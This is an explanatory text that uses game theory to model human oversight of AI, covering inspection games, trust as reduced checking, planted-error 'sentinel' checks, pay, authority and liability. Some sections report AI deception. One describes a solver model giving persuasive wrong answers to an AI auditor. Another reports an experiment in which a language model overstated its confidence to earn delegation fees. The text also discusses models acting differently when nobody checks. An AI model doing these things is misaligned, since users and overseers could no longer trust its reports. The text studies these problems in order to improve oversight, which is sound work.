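The developer cuts corners in a share p of releases, and the overseer checks a release with probability e. Checking is worthwhile for the overseer if 10p > 1. Cutting corners is worthwhile for the developer if 2(1 − e) − 8e = 2 − 10e > 0. In equilibrium, therefore, the developer cuts corners 10 percent of the time and the overseer checks 20 percent of the time.

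If the developer's loss rises from 8 to 18, cutting corners is worthwhile only when 2 − 20e is above zero, so checking falls to 10 percent. Corner-cutting stays at 10 percent, because the rate that leaves the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking depends only on her own payoffs. The heavier penalty deters the developer at first, but the overseer then finds fewer problems and checks less, until cutting corners is worthwhile again. The share of releases with an undetected problem rises from 8 to 9 percent, and the overseer's average loss stays at 1 per release.

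Making checks less burdensome would help more. If each check reduced the overseer's payoff by 0.5, corner-cutting would fall to 5 percent. The overseer could also do better by committing to a checking rate in advance. If the developer believed that she would check 21 percent of releases whatever happened, it would never cut corners, and she would lose only 0.21 per release. With the heavier penalty, checking 11 percent would be enough. But this commitment is hard to keep, because she gains nothing from checking once the developer always tests properly.

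### What people do in the laboratory

The prediction that a penalty changes only the other side's behaviour holds only if players respond to their opponent's payoffs rather than their own. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested whether people do this. The experiment put 196 people into groups of four, which were reshuffled over 30 rounds. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A theft gained the thief 5 and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 and earned the inspector 10 if it caught a thief. The punishment was 6 in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups faced the lower punishment first, and others the higher.

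The theory predicts theft in 50 percent of cases under either punishment. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds in each of the two experiments.

| | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment of 6 | 50% | 54–66% and 64–72% | 83% | 48–56% and 54–64% |
| Punishment of 25 | 50% | 33–46% and 44–52% | 20% | 31–40% and 42–56% |

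Inspectors did relax when the punishment rose, but much less than the theory predicts, and theft also fell. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) varied the inspectors' rewards instead, with 200 participants. Better rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which it doesn't predict. People evidently respond to their own incentives as well as to their opponent's behaviour. They may also need more practice than these experiments gave them, since Rauhut (2009) found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in inspection situations.

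Rauhut and Junker roughly reproduced their results with simulated players whose decisions were about half random. Such randomness pulls both rates towards 50 percent, so other explanations, such as a reluctance to steal, could also fit the results.

Heavy penalties worked better in the experiment than the theory predicts, but they reduced undetected thefts only slightly. At the midpoints of the ranges, about 28 percent of opportunities led to an undetected theft under the light punishment and about 25 percent under the heavy one. Weaker inspection offset most of the deterrent effect. A company that tracks its overseers' habits over thousands of releases might also behave more as the theory predicts than volunteers do in 30 rounds.

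### Circling the equilibrium

Even players who respond sensibly to experience may never settle at the equilibrium. *Replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology, shows why. It describes large populations in which people copy those who do better than they do. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With many developers and many overseers playing the original game, this gives

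rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × (2 − 10e)

rate of change of e = e × (1 − e) × (10p − 1).

At the equilibrium, the checking rate is 20 percent, the corner-cutting rate is 10 percent, and neither changes. Suppose instead that both start at 20 percent. Checking is then worth the effort, so it becomes more common. This makes cutting corners a losing strategy, and corner-cutting declines until checking is no longer worth the effort. Overseers then check less, and corner-cutting rises again.

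| Point in the cycle | Corner-cutting | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Most corner-cutting | 20% | 20% |
| Most checking | 10% | 32% |
| Least corner-cutting | 4% | 20% |
| Least checking | 10% | 11% |

The populations then return to where they started and repeat the cycle. The quantity p × (1 − p)⁹ × e² × (1 − e)⁸ stays constant throughout. It is largest at the equilibrium, so populations that start anywhere else never reach it. In the earlier examples of mutual adjustment, each side had a best level of effort or delegation to return to, which damped the swings. Here each side is indifferent at the equilibrium, so the swings don't shrink.

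Over a full cycle, corner-cutting still averages 10 percent and checking 20 percent. Rauhut and Junker found the same pattern in simulated players who responded to the average of their past experience, with no randomness in their decisions. The players' rates oscillated widely around the equilibrium but matched it on average. Adding a little randomness quickly shrank the oscillations. Because of these cycles, an organisation that audits its overseers while corner-cutting is rare could conclude that it has solved the problem when checking is about to decline.

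### An AI solver and an AI auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two AI models in training. A solver answers questions and may produce something persuasive but wrong. An auditor decides whether to challenge each answer. The solver gains some amount from misbehaving, for instance because its earlier training favoured confident answers, and loses some reward when the auditor catches it. In equilibrium,

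chance of an audit = gain from misbehaving / reward lost when caught

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

With a gain of 2, a lost reward of 10, a catch worth 10 and an audit costing 1, these formulas give the same rates as the developer's game, 20 and 90 percent. Adding a cost to the auditor of 2 for each false alarm lowers the share of good answers from 90 to 75 percent, because the auditor then needs a higher rate of misbehaviour before it is willing to challenge any answer.

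Ideally, the solver would behave well and the auditor would rarely need to act, but that outcome isn't an equilibrium. The players generally don't converge to the mixed equilibrium, so Agarwal, Lin and colleagues change the rewards during training. The models learn gradually, so a controller may be able to keep them near the desired outcome by adjusting the rewards before they drift away.

An experiment tested this with two copies of a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test that it predicted the program would fail. After each round of training, the controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results. It scored a correct program at 1, a bug that the auditor caught at 0.5, declining at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed bug at −1.

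Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the solver answered wrongly fell from 62 to 29 percent. It stayed around 60 percent with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and when the solver trained alone. On 400 new problems from another test, the share was 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for one of the fixed-reward versions. But declining to answer lowers this share just as a correct answer does. On the new problems, the solver declined so often that it solved fewer overall than the fixed-reward version, although it was right more often when it did answer.

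Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The experiment compares ways of setting rewards and doesn't directly test the part of the theory most relevant to human oversight, which is the prediction that heavier penalties for the solver reduce the auditor's effort.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

In the inspection game, each check is a separate decision. Someone who uses the same AI system for months can instead watch it closely at first, then less closely if it behaves well. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) defines trusting a partner as checking its actions less often.

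Han and colleagues use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means cutting corners and cooperating means not doing so. A well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so it has to check that move every round. Models usually assume that checking doesn't affect a player's payoff, but in this one each check reduces it. The trusting strategy in their model plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin. It then cooperates every round and checks the partner's moves only occasionally, at random. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat.

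Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, and the trusting strategy checks every round until it reaches a margin of three, then checks with a one in four chance. Against a reliable partner, tit-for-tat makes ten checks and the trusting strategy makes 4.75 on average. The trusting strategy does worse against a partner who cooperates for three rounds and then defects. Tit-for-tat loses one round, while the trusting strategy loses about 3.5 before a check reveals the defection.

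Han and colleagues find that trusting can beat tit-for-tat when checking takes enough effort to matter, and that it does best in long relationships with moderate stakes. They expect people to rely on trust more with AI systems than with other people, because an AI system's actions are harder to verify.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other two-player games, including coordination games. When checking takes effort, trust increases cooperation most where the temptation to defect is strong, and least in coordination games. Trust helps in every type of game if players defect by mistake at a moderate rate. Two tit-for-tat players start retaliating against each other after a single mistake, whereas a trusting player often doesn't notice it and keeps cooperating.

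This last benefit doesn't carry over to oversight so easily. In the model, overlooking a slip preserves a valuable relationship in exchange for one bad round, whereas an overseer who overlooks one may have approved a wrong diagnosis.

Defining trust by behaviour lets researchers measure it in both people and machines without asking what either believes. But people also check less when they are tired or don't care about the result, and under this definition, that also counts as trust. A study that measured only checking therefore couldn't distinguish an overseer who had good reasons for confidence from one who was bored.

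### Users who check and developers who choose

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, combine this idea of trust with a developer who chooses how safe to be. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users have five strategies:

- **Always use** the system, without checking.
- **Never use** it.
- **Tit-for-tat**: use it at first, check every round, and stop using it when it turns out to be unsafe.
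- **Trusting**: play tit-for-tat until the system has been safe for several rounds in a row, then keep using it and check only occasionally.
- **Distrusting**: play tit-for-tat until it has been unsafe for several rounds in a row, then stay away and check only occasionally.

The table gives average payoffs per round over ten rounds. A safe system is worth 4 to a user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 from each use, safety and a check each cost 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system in use is only 0.1. The thresholds and the chance of an occasional check are the same as in the ten-round example above.

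| User's strategy | User, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, safe system | Developer, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trusting | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrusting | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns more from users who never check, but loses nine tenths of its income from those who do. If everyone uses the system, safety is more profitable as long as at least 12 percent of users follow one of the three checking strategies. The remaining users benefit without checking, so each user who checks would be better off leaving it to others. The share who check can therefore fall below 12 percent, even though everyone is then worse off.

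Bashir and colleagues use replicator dynamics to find where developers and users can settle. There are three stable outcomes in which everyone on each side does the same thing:

| Outcome | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that nobody uses | An unsafe system leaves users worse off than no system |
| Unsafe systems that everyone uses | An unsafe system still benefits users, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
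| Safe systems that everyone uses | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

If unsafe systems harm users and the penalty is large, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and which one the market reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose the penalty is 1 and users either always use the system or never do. Developers then do better by being safe only if more than half of users use the system, and users do better by using it only if more than a sixth of developers are safe. A market that begins with suspicious users and unsafe developers can stay that way despite the penalty.

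The cost of checking affects which outcome the market reaches, although it appears in none of these conditions. It also affects whether users can keep developers safe when the penalty is too small to do so. In simulations with the small penalty, developers quickly became safe when the checking cost was low. At a cost of 0.5, use without checking spread until developers became unsafe, vigilant users returned, and the cycle began again, much as in the inspection game. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and almost everyone stopped using the technology.

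Bashir and colleagues link the cycles to a mixed equilibrium in which some people always use the system and others never do. But under their conditions, this equilibrium exists only if the penalty is at least as large as the cost of safety, and in this simulation it is smaller. Their conditions also imply that universal use of safe systems isn't stable with such a small penalty, so the good result with cheap checks may last a long time without being permanent.

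Safe systems lasted longer in a version where 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. Most developers stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, and safety collapsed only at 2. These learners occasionally try something at random, which keeps a few users checking. When they experimented ten times as much, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. When they learned faster, users stopped checking sooner, and safety collapsed at 1.5.

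The paper concludes that safe, widely used systems need both affordable checking and penalties larger than the cost of safety. That is a reasonable reading of the simulations, but in the model a large enough penalty can sustain this outcome without any checking. An unsafe developer is penalized whenever someone uses its system, whether or not that user checks. In the inspection game, a heavier penalty left corner-cutting unchanged because the developer is penalized only if the overseer catches it, and she checks less when violations become rare. A regulator with a fixed inspection budget resembles the paper's model, while one that moves its staff elsewhere after a few years with few violations resembles the inspection game.

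In both models, a check always reveals the truth. If checks sometimes missed unsafe AI, unsafe developers would lose fewer customers, so more users would have to check to keep developers acting safely.

### An AI that gains from being relied on

Users may have little information about an AI's reliability except its own statements about how likely it is to be right. *The Confidence Game*, by Arghal and colleagues, models an agent that earns fees and knows whether each task is easy or hard for it. The agent reports either high or low confidence. Some agents always report honestly, and others report whatever earns the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind she is dealing with or how often the agent finds tasks easy, and she sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

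Suppose she wants at least a 70 percent chance of success, and the agent succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy and every strategic agent always claims high confidence, a high report meets her standard only if she thinks the agent has at least a one in three chance of being honest. Her beliefs lead to one of three kinds of behaviour in the last round of the game:

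- **Conditional trust**: she delegates after a high report and does the task herself after a low one. Every strategic agent therefore reports high.
- **Distrust**: she does everything herself, because too many high reports could be bluffs.
- **Blind trust**: she delegates whatever the agent reports. This can happen when she thinks the agent is very able but quite possibly strategic, so that even a low report probably comes from an easy task.

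Universal honesty can't last, because users who believed every report would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a high report. An agent could then give a high report on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

If another round remains and the user trusts a strategic agent enough to forgive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task by overstating its confidence. If one failure would end the user's trust, the agent's choice depends on how much it values the future. A bluff on a hard task fails 60 percent of the time, so the agent always bluffs if today's fee is worth more to it than 60 percent of the next one. A more patient agent bluffs only sometimes, and does so more often the more honest the user believes it to be. An agent may also understate its confidence to avoid a revealing failure, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are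 honest.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones. In settings where the theory predicts that the agent will bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72 percent of them, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

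It also exaggerated on real maths questions, where it had to judge its own chances. It overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 inside it. When it claimed at least 90 percent confidence, 87 percent of its answers were correct outside the game, compared with 74 percent inside it.

The researchers calculated that a user who believed the reports in the first experiment would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she were suspicious of the reports, she would recover less than a third of that loss. If an agent reports high confidence on both easy and hard tasks, even a user who knows that it bluffs can't tell which reports to ignore.

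These experiments used a calculation in place of a human user and had the model play a role in which delegation earned it a fee. The results show that a model can respond to such an incentive when its instructions describe one, but not how often deployed assistants face one.

### Whose interests?

A company has interests because it gains from sales and loses from fines. In *Trust or Check?*, the developer is the player, and the AI is its product. Han and colleagues also model an AI agent as pursuing its designer's goals. On this view, "an AI's interests" means the interests of whoever built it.

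The shorthand fails when training produces behaviour that the developer didn't choose. Arghal and colleagues point out that an AI's drive for engagement or revenue need not be malicious or designed, because training on human feedback can produce manipulative or flattering behaviour. If the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, a model may learn to bluff even if the developer loses customers as a result. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues say a model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Replicator dynamics doesn't require players to reason about rewards either, since a strategy spreads if it earns more than average.

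By that standard, a trained system is a player while its behaviour is still adjusting to the consequences. If a model has finished training and behaves the same way however closely people check it, it is not a player, and its overseer can again treat its error rate as fixed. The developer is still a player because it decides what to train and release next. A model can also be a player without further training if it adapts to incentives described in its instructions, as the model in *The Confidence Game* did.

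The distinction between the AI's interests and its developer's matters because they call for different remedies. A fine can change what a developer tests and releases, but it doesn't alter the next answer from a model already in use. Changing the training rewards can alter the model, but the developer still has the same reasons to cut corners. To find out which of them is responsible for a pattern of errors, an investigator could vary the chance of a check and see which one responds. If the same model errs more when there are signs that nobody will check, the model itself is responding. If only later versions get worse after users stop checking, the cause is more likely how the developer trains and tests them.

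## How pay, planted errors, authority and liability change effort

An organisation that wants more checking can raise the overseer's stake by paying for correct work. But effort depends on the error rate times the stake, so the reward has to grow as errors become rarer.

Suppose that pay is the overseer's only stake in the running example, and that she earns R for each correct output. Her best effort is then p × R/5, so an effort of 0.5 requires

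R = 2.5/p.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 24 | 475 |
| 1% | 250 | 249 | 49,750 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 2,499 | about 5 million |

The disutility of her effort is only 0.63 per output in every row. The rest of her pay is a windfall for outputs that the AI got right without her. At a 1 percent error rate, she would earn 247.50 per output for accepting everything and 248.75 for working at half effort.

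Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to a Knowledge at Wharton summary, partly written by AI, a rational firm might respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect on pay in finance. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the pay workers earn beyond what their effort requires.

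The running example shows when each response makes sense. Suppose a missed error costs the organisation 1,000, and the organisation chooses the reward that minimises its total cost.

| AI error rate | Effort it pays for | Average pay per output | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 7% | 0.36 | 24 | 45 | 69 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

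An organisation should prefer a less reliable AI only when the alternative is a modest improvement. If its current AI has a 10 percent error rate, it should turn down an upgrade to 7 percent, because full checking would become too expensive and the AI would still make too many errors to go unchecked. It should accept an upgrade to 1 percent and stop paying for checks.

Knowledge at Wharton also reports that firms benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If an AI's overall error rate is 1 percent and all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks that everyone can identify, the error rate on those tasks is 10 percent. The organisation can pay 25 per correct output on those tasks and nothing on the rest. Getting half effort on the error-prone tasks then costs 2.4 per output, averaged over all outputs, instead of 249.

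### Can a cleverer pay rule avoid the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the average payment must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. Random spot checks don't help, because most of the outputs they cover were correct before the overseer saw them.

For a wider class of rules, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and for agreement with other workers, they derive a lower bound of C × log(1/p) if the worker is indifferent to risk. The bound arises because effort has little effect on accuracy when the AI is good. In the running example at half effort, pay has to rise with accuracy at a rate of 1.25/(1 − accuracy), which increases as accuracy approaches 100 percent. These increases in pay add up to a logarithm, so each tenfold fall in the error rate adds about 2.9 to the pay instead of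 multiplying it by ten.

The proof requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An organisation that knows the rate can do better by adapting the rule to it. If the rate is 1 percent, it could pay 411 for each error-free batch of 100 outputs. The overseer's best choice would then be half effort, which earns the bonus 61 percent of the time, for average pay of about 2.5 per output. If the rate is 0.1 percent, paying ten times as much for each error-free batch of 1,000 would have the same effect at the same average cost per output. However, the organisation would have to find out whether each batch is free of errors, and if it can do that easily, it hardly needs an overseer.

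The bound assumes that pay is never negative, so fines are another way around it. A fine of 250 for each missed error creates the same incentive as a reward of 250 for each correct output. At a 1 percent error rate and half effort, the overseer would pay an average of 1.25 per output, which a small wage could offset. But at a 0.1 percent error rate, the same incentive would require a fine of 2,500 for each missed error, which many employees could not afford.

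### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose *sentinel tasks*, in which the organisation deliberately shows the overseer a wrong AI output and already knows the right answer. She knows how common these tasks are but not which ones they are, and she earns a bonus for each planted error she corrects. If ρ is the share of sentinels and b the bonus, a worker who is indifferent to risk raises effort until

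ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e).

This is the earlier best-response formula with ρ in place of the AI's error rate and b in place of the stake. If 5 percent of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 50, the overseer in the running example works at half effort. She earns the bonus on one task in 40, so the organisation pays an average of 1.25 per task, whether the AI errs on 10 percent of tasks or 0.1 percent.

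Part of the saving comes from paying only for corrections, and a bounty on real errors would do the same. At a 0.1 percent error rate, a bounty of 2,500 would sustain half effort at the same average cost of 1.25 per output. But a reviewer who handles 100 outputs a week would collect it about once every 20 weeks, and a risk-averse reviewer would value such a rare payment at less than its average. Sentinels replace it with smaller, more frequent bonuses.

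Sentinels also remove the reason to prefer a less reliable AI. Full effort costs the organisation 5 per output at any error rate, so the organisation's total cost with the 7 percent AI falls from 69 to 5. With the 1 percent AI, the organisation would now keep the human, because full effort costs 5 and leaving the errors in costs 10. These figures leave out the cost of making sentinels and the time overseers spend on them.

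Organisations can use sentinels to measure effort as well as reward it. If an overseer corrects half of the planted errors, she and the organisation can both estimate her catch rate at 50%. She needs that estimate to work out the AI's error rate from the errors she notices. With 50 sentinels in 1,000 tasks, however, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Yin and colleagues apply the scheme to data labelling, where a researcher has a fixed budget and wants the most precise statistical estimate. The researcher already knows the labels on sentinel tasks, so these add nothing to the estimate. Using more sentinels improves the other labels but leaves fewer of them. In one version of the problem, where the share of sentinels is fixed, the best bonus makes average spending on bonuses equal to the fixed payment per task.

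They tested the method in simulations using two existing datasets, one from a survey about messages that Joe Biden and Donald Trump sent after the 2020 election and one on the structure of proteins. For an equally precise estimate, the method cost about 80 percent less than three other ways of collecting labels in the survey test, and about 70 percent less in the protein test. The other methods had to pay enough to sustain an effort of 0.8. No human annotators took part, and the simulated workers followed the assumed formulas, so the savings are what the scheme would achieve if real people behaved the same way.

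### What could go wrong with sentinels

An overseer who recognises a planted error can save her effort for those tasks. Suppose she can spot half of the sentinels at a glance because the errors look artificial. Sentinels make up only 2.6 percent of the remaining tasks, so she puts an effort of 0.26 into those tasks. She catches every sentinel she recognises and 26 percent of the others, so her measured catch rate rises from 50 to 63 percent while her catch rate for real errors falls to 26 percent. An organisation that relied on the sentinel score would think checking had improved.

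Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI made in the past and people have since corrected, because they don't look artificial. But the supply is limited, and an updated model may no longer make the same kinds of mistakes. Altering correct outputs is easier to do at scale, but the changes have to resemble the AI's own errors. When the label is a number, a small alteration may fall within the accepted margin of error and a large one may be obvious. Yin and colleagues argue that a perfect resemblance matters less in tasks such as proofreading, where finding an error takes much more effort than fixing it. Even then, the planted errors must be hard enough to find that the overseer has to read carefully.

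The organisation also has to remove the planted errors that the overseer misses. If 50 of 1,000 tasks contain planted errors, an overseer at half effort misses 25 of them, compared with only about 5 real errors if the AI errs 1 percent of the time. A labelling company can discard the planted errors afterwards. The risk is greater where approval takes effect at once, as when a programmer allows a command to run, because the system must intercept the planted action before it does harm.

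Airport security software known as threat image projection, for example, adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was false. Missing a planted picture harms nobody. Airports can measure how often screeners notice these pictures, but real bombs are too rare to show whether screeners would notice them equally often. A good score on planted pictures is therefore weaker evidence of security than it appears, especially if experienced screeners learn to recognise the pictures.

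Planted errors could also damage trust in a good AI. If 5 percent of outputs are planted errors and the AI gets 1 percent of the rest wrong, about 6 percent of the outputs the overseer sees are wrong. If she doesn't allow for the planted errors, she will think the AI's error rate is about six times what it is and may overrule good advice, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did. The organisation can reduce this risk by announcing the share of planted errors, which the scheme requires anyway, and by pointing out each planted error after she has dealt with it.

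### Paying people to think for themselves

Another approach is to pay for the decision to work without the AI. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person may accept an AI that is less accurate than they are because solving the task takes effort. The paper proposes a bonus θ for each task that the person solves independently and correctly. With effort cost λ and stake S, someone who would be right with probability P accepts the AI only if its chance of being right is at least

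P + (θ × P − λ)/S.

The bias towards the AI disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P, the effort cost divided by the person's accuracy. In the earlier example, with an effort cost of 1, a stake of 10 and a person who is right 90 percent of the time, this bonus is about 1.11. A bonus of 2 would be too large, because the person would then reject any AI that is right less than 98 percent of the time.

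The researchers tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose their own. They were split evenly among three pay schemes with the same maximum payment. One had no bonus, another offered a bonus on every image, and the third offered a larger bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

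| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving it correctly | – | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
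| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Unlike the bonuses in the knapsack experiment, these clearly changed what people did, but part of the change was only in appearance. Many participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer. Some of them must have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had chosen to solve tasks only to collect the bonus. People can click "solve" without doing the work, but they have to find the error to correct a hidden sentinel.

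The bonus on uncertain images looks better because it directs effort to where people can add most, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak. The paper reports the overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant (t = 5.04). But the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people in each group would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5. The paper's weighting of participants probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The fall in direct acceptance of the AI's answers is large enough to be credible despite this problem.

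The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly by increasing their mental load. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 without a bonus and 17 with a bonus on every image. The best scheme therefore depends on whether an organisation cares more about the share of decisions that are correct or the number of correct decisions in a given time.

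### Authority as a source of motivation

Athey and colleagues consider an employer who can't reward effort directly and can change only who decides and how good the AI is. The employer and a human agent want to choose a project but don't know what the projects are worth. The agent learns this with a probability equal to her effort, and the AI learns it with probability E. The agent's favourite project is worth 1 to her and α to the employer, and the employer's favourite is worth 1 to the employer and β to the agent.

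If the AI has authority, the agent's effort matters only when the AI has learned nothing, because otherwise the AI chooses the employer's favourite. Her effort always matters if she has authority, because it lets her replace the AI's choice with her own. If effort e has a cost of ½ × e², her best effort is 1 − E when the AI has authority and 1 − βE when she does.

The table shows the employer's average payoff with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

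| AI's chance of learning the answer | Human effort: human decides | Human effort: AI decides | Employer's payoff: human decides | Employer's payoff: AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

When the AI succeeds 40 or 60 percent of the time, the employer should let the human decide. She sometimes chooses a project the employer likes less, but her extra effort is worth more than that loss. At 80 percent, the AI should decide. The employer would still rather have no AI than have to use one that succeeds 40 or 60 percent of the time. As in the contracting paradox, a mediocre AI reduces human effort without being good enough to replace it.

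Athey and colleagues use "unreliable AI" for an AI that the employer deliberately keeps below its technical potential, and "antagonistic AI" for one with a bias that the human dislikes. Suppose that in the 40 percent case, a bias lowers the value of the AI's choice from 0.5 to 0.3 for the human and from 1 to 0.8 for the employer. If the human has authority, her effort rises from 0.8 to 0.88 because she is keener to avoid the AI's choice, and the employer's payoff rises from 0.72 to 0.74. This is still less than the employer would get without an AI. If the AI had authority, the bias wouldn't motivate her because she couldn't overrule it.

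Making an AI worse is a drastic way to motivate someone, and it makes sense in this model partly because the employer can't pay bonuses or plant errors. It also works only if human effort responds strongly to the AI's quality, and Dell'Acqua's experiment gives only weak evidence that a less accurate AI leads to better decisions. Leaving the human in charge is less wasteful than degrading the AI. *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, a Stanford HAI article about this research, gives the example of drivers who may stop checking their mirrors if an AI system has too much authority. But formal authority won't necessarily have the same effect on an overseer who has no favourite project to defend and whose only task is to catch the AI's mistakes.

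### Dividing liability

When an error harms somebody outside the organisation, the law can make either the user or the manufacturer pay. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model how this choice affects the user's effort and the AI's accuracy. A manufacturer with no competitors chooses its AI's accuracy and price. A user, such as a doctor, then decides how much effort to put into her own judgement.

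The AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and the doctor's effort may reveal whether treatment would help an ill patient. She treats the patient if the AI predicts illness, unless she discovers that treatment would be useless. Her effort prevents some harm because she withholds useless treatment from patients who may not even be ill, but it doesn't directly detect the AI's mistakes.

If the user knows how accurate the AI is, she should bear all the liability. She then has the right incentive to make an effort. The manufacturer also has the right incentive to invest in accuracy, because it can charge more for an AI that saves her from paying damages. Moving part of the liability to the manufacturer would unnecessarily weaken her incentive.

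But if she overestimates the AI's accuracy, she makes too little effort, and the price she is willing to pay no longer reflects the true value of a more accurate AI. If she notices only part of each improvement, the manufacturer invests too little.

An invented example shows how the two choices change together. Suppose a wrong treatment causes a harm of 20, and treatment helps half of ill patients and is worth 20 to each of them. The doctor's effort cost is the same as in the running example, and she thinks the AI's error rate is half what it really is. Achieving an error rate of p costs the manufacturer 0.0725/p per case.

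| Share of liability on the user | AI error rate | User's effort | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% | 0.10 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 8.1% | 0.04 | 2.10 |
| 0 | 7.0% | 0 | 2.09 |
| Best possible choices by both | 7.1% | 0.14 | 2.06 |

Moving liability to the manufacturer makes the AI more accurate, but the user makes less effort because she pays less of the damages and expects fewer errors. The total cost falls in this case because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of effort. No division of liability achieves the best result, which requires both a more accurate AI and a more careful user.

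Obidzinski and Oytana show that shared liability can also increase the user's effort, but only if the manufacturer responds by making the AI less accurate. With the effort cost used here, her effort is proportional to her share of liability times the error rate she perceives. If her share is halved, the perceived error rate must more than double for her to work harder. The manufacturer might reduce accuracy if the user had been overestimating the value of each improvement, because it would then have invested too much in accuracy. This is less likely for a very accurate AI. The user thinks such an AI is closer to perfect than it is, so perceived accuracy has less room to rise than true accuracy, and she is less likely to overestimate further improvements.

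A court could instead hold the manufacturer liable only if its AI fell below a minimum standard. But the court would need to know what accuracy was achievable and how much the manufacturer had invested. A minimum standard also would not prevent excessive accuracy. Correcting the user's beliefs would address the cause directly, but Obidzinski and Oytana note that a manufacturer without competitors has no reason to correct them.

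These results assume that the user and the manufacturer can both pay the full damages. They also assume that liability makes the user put in more effort, which may not work if she can't judge the AI's output. De Chiara, Manna and Singh find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that holding an AI's operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves. If the liability per error is fixed, effort falls as errors become rarer, so a rule that keeps people checking today's system may do little to make them check a more accurate one.
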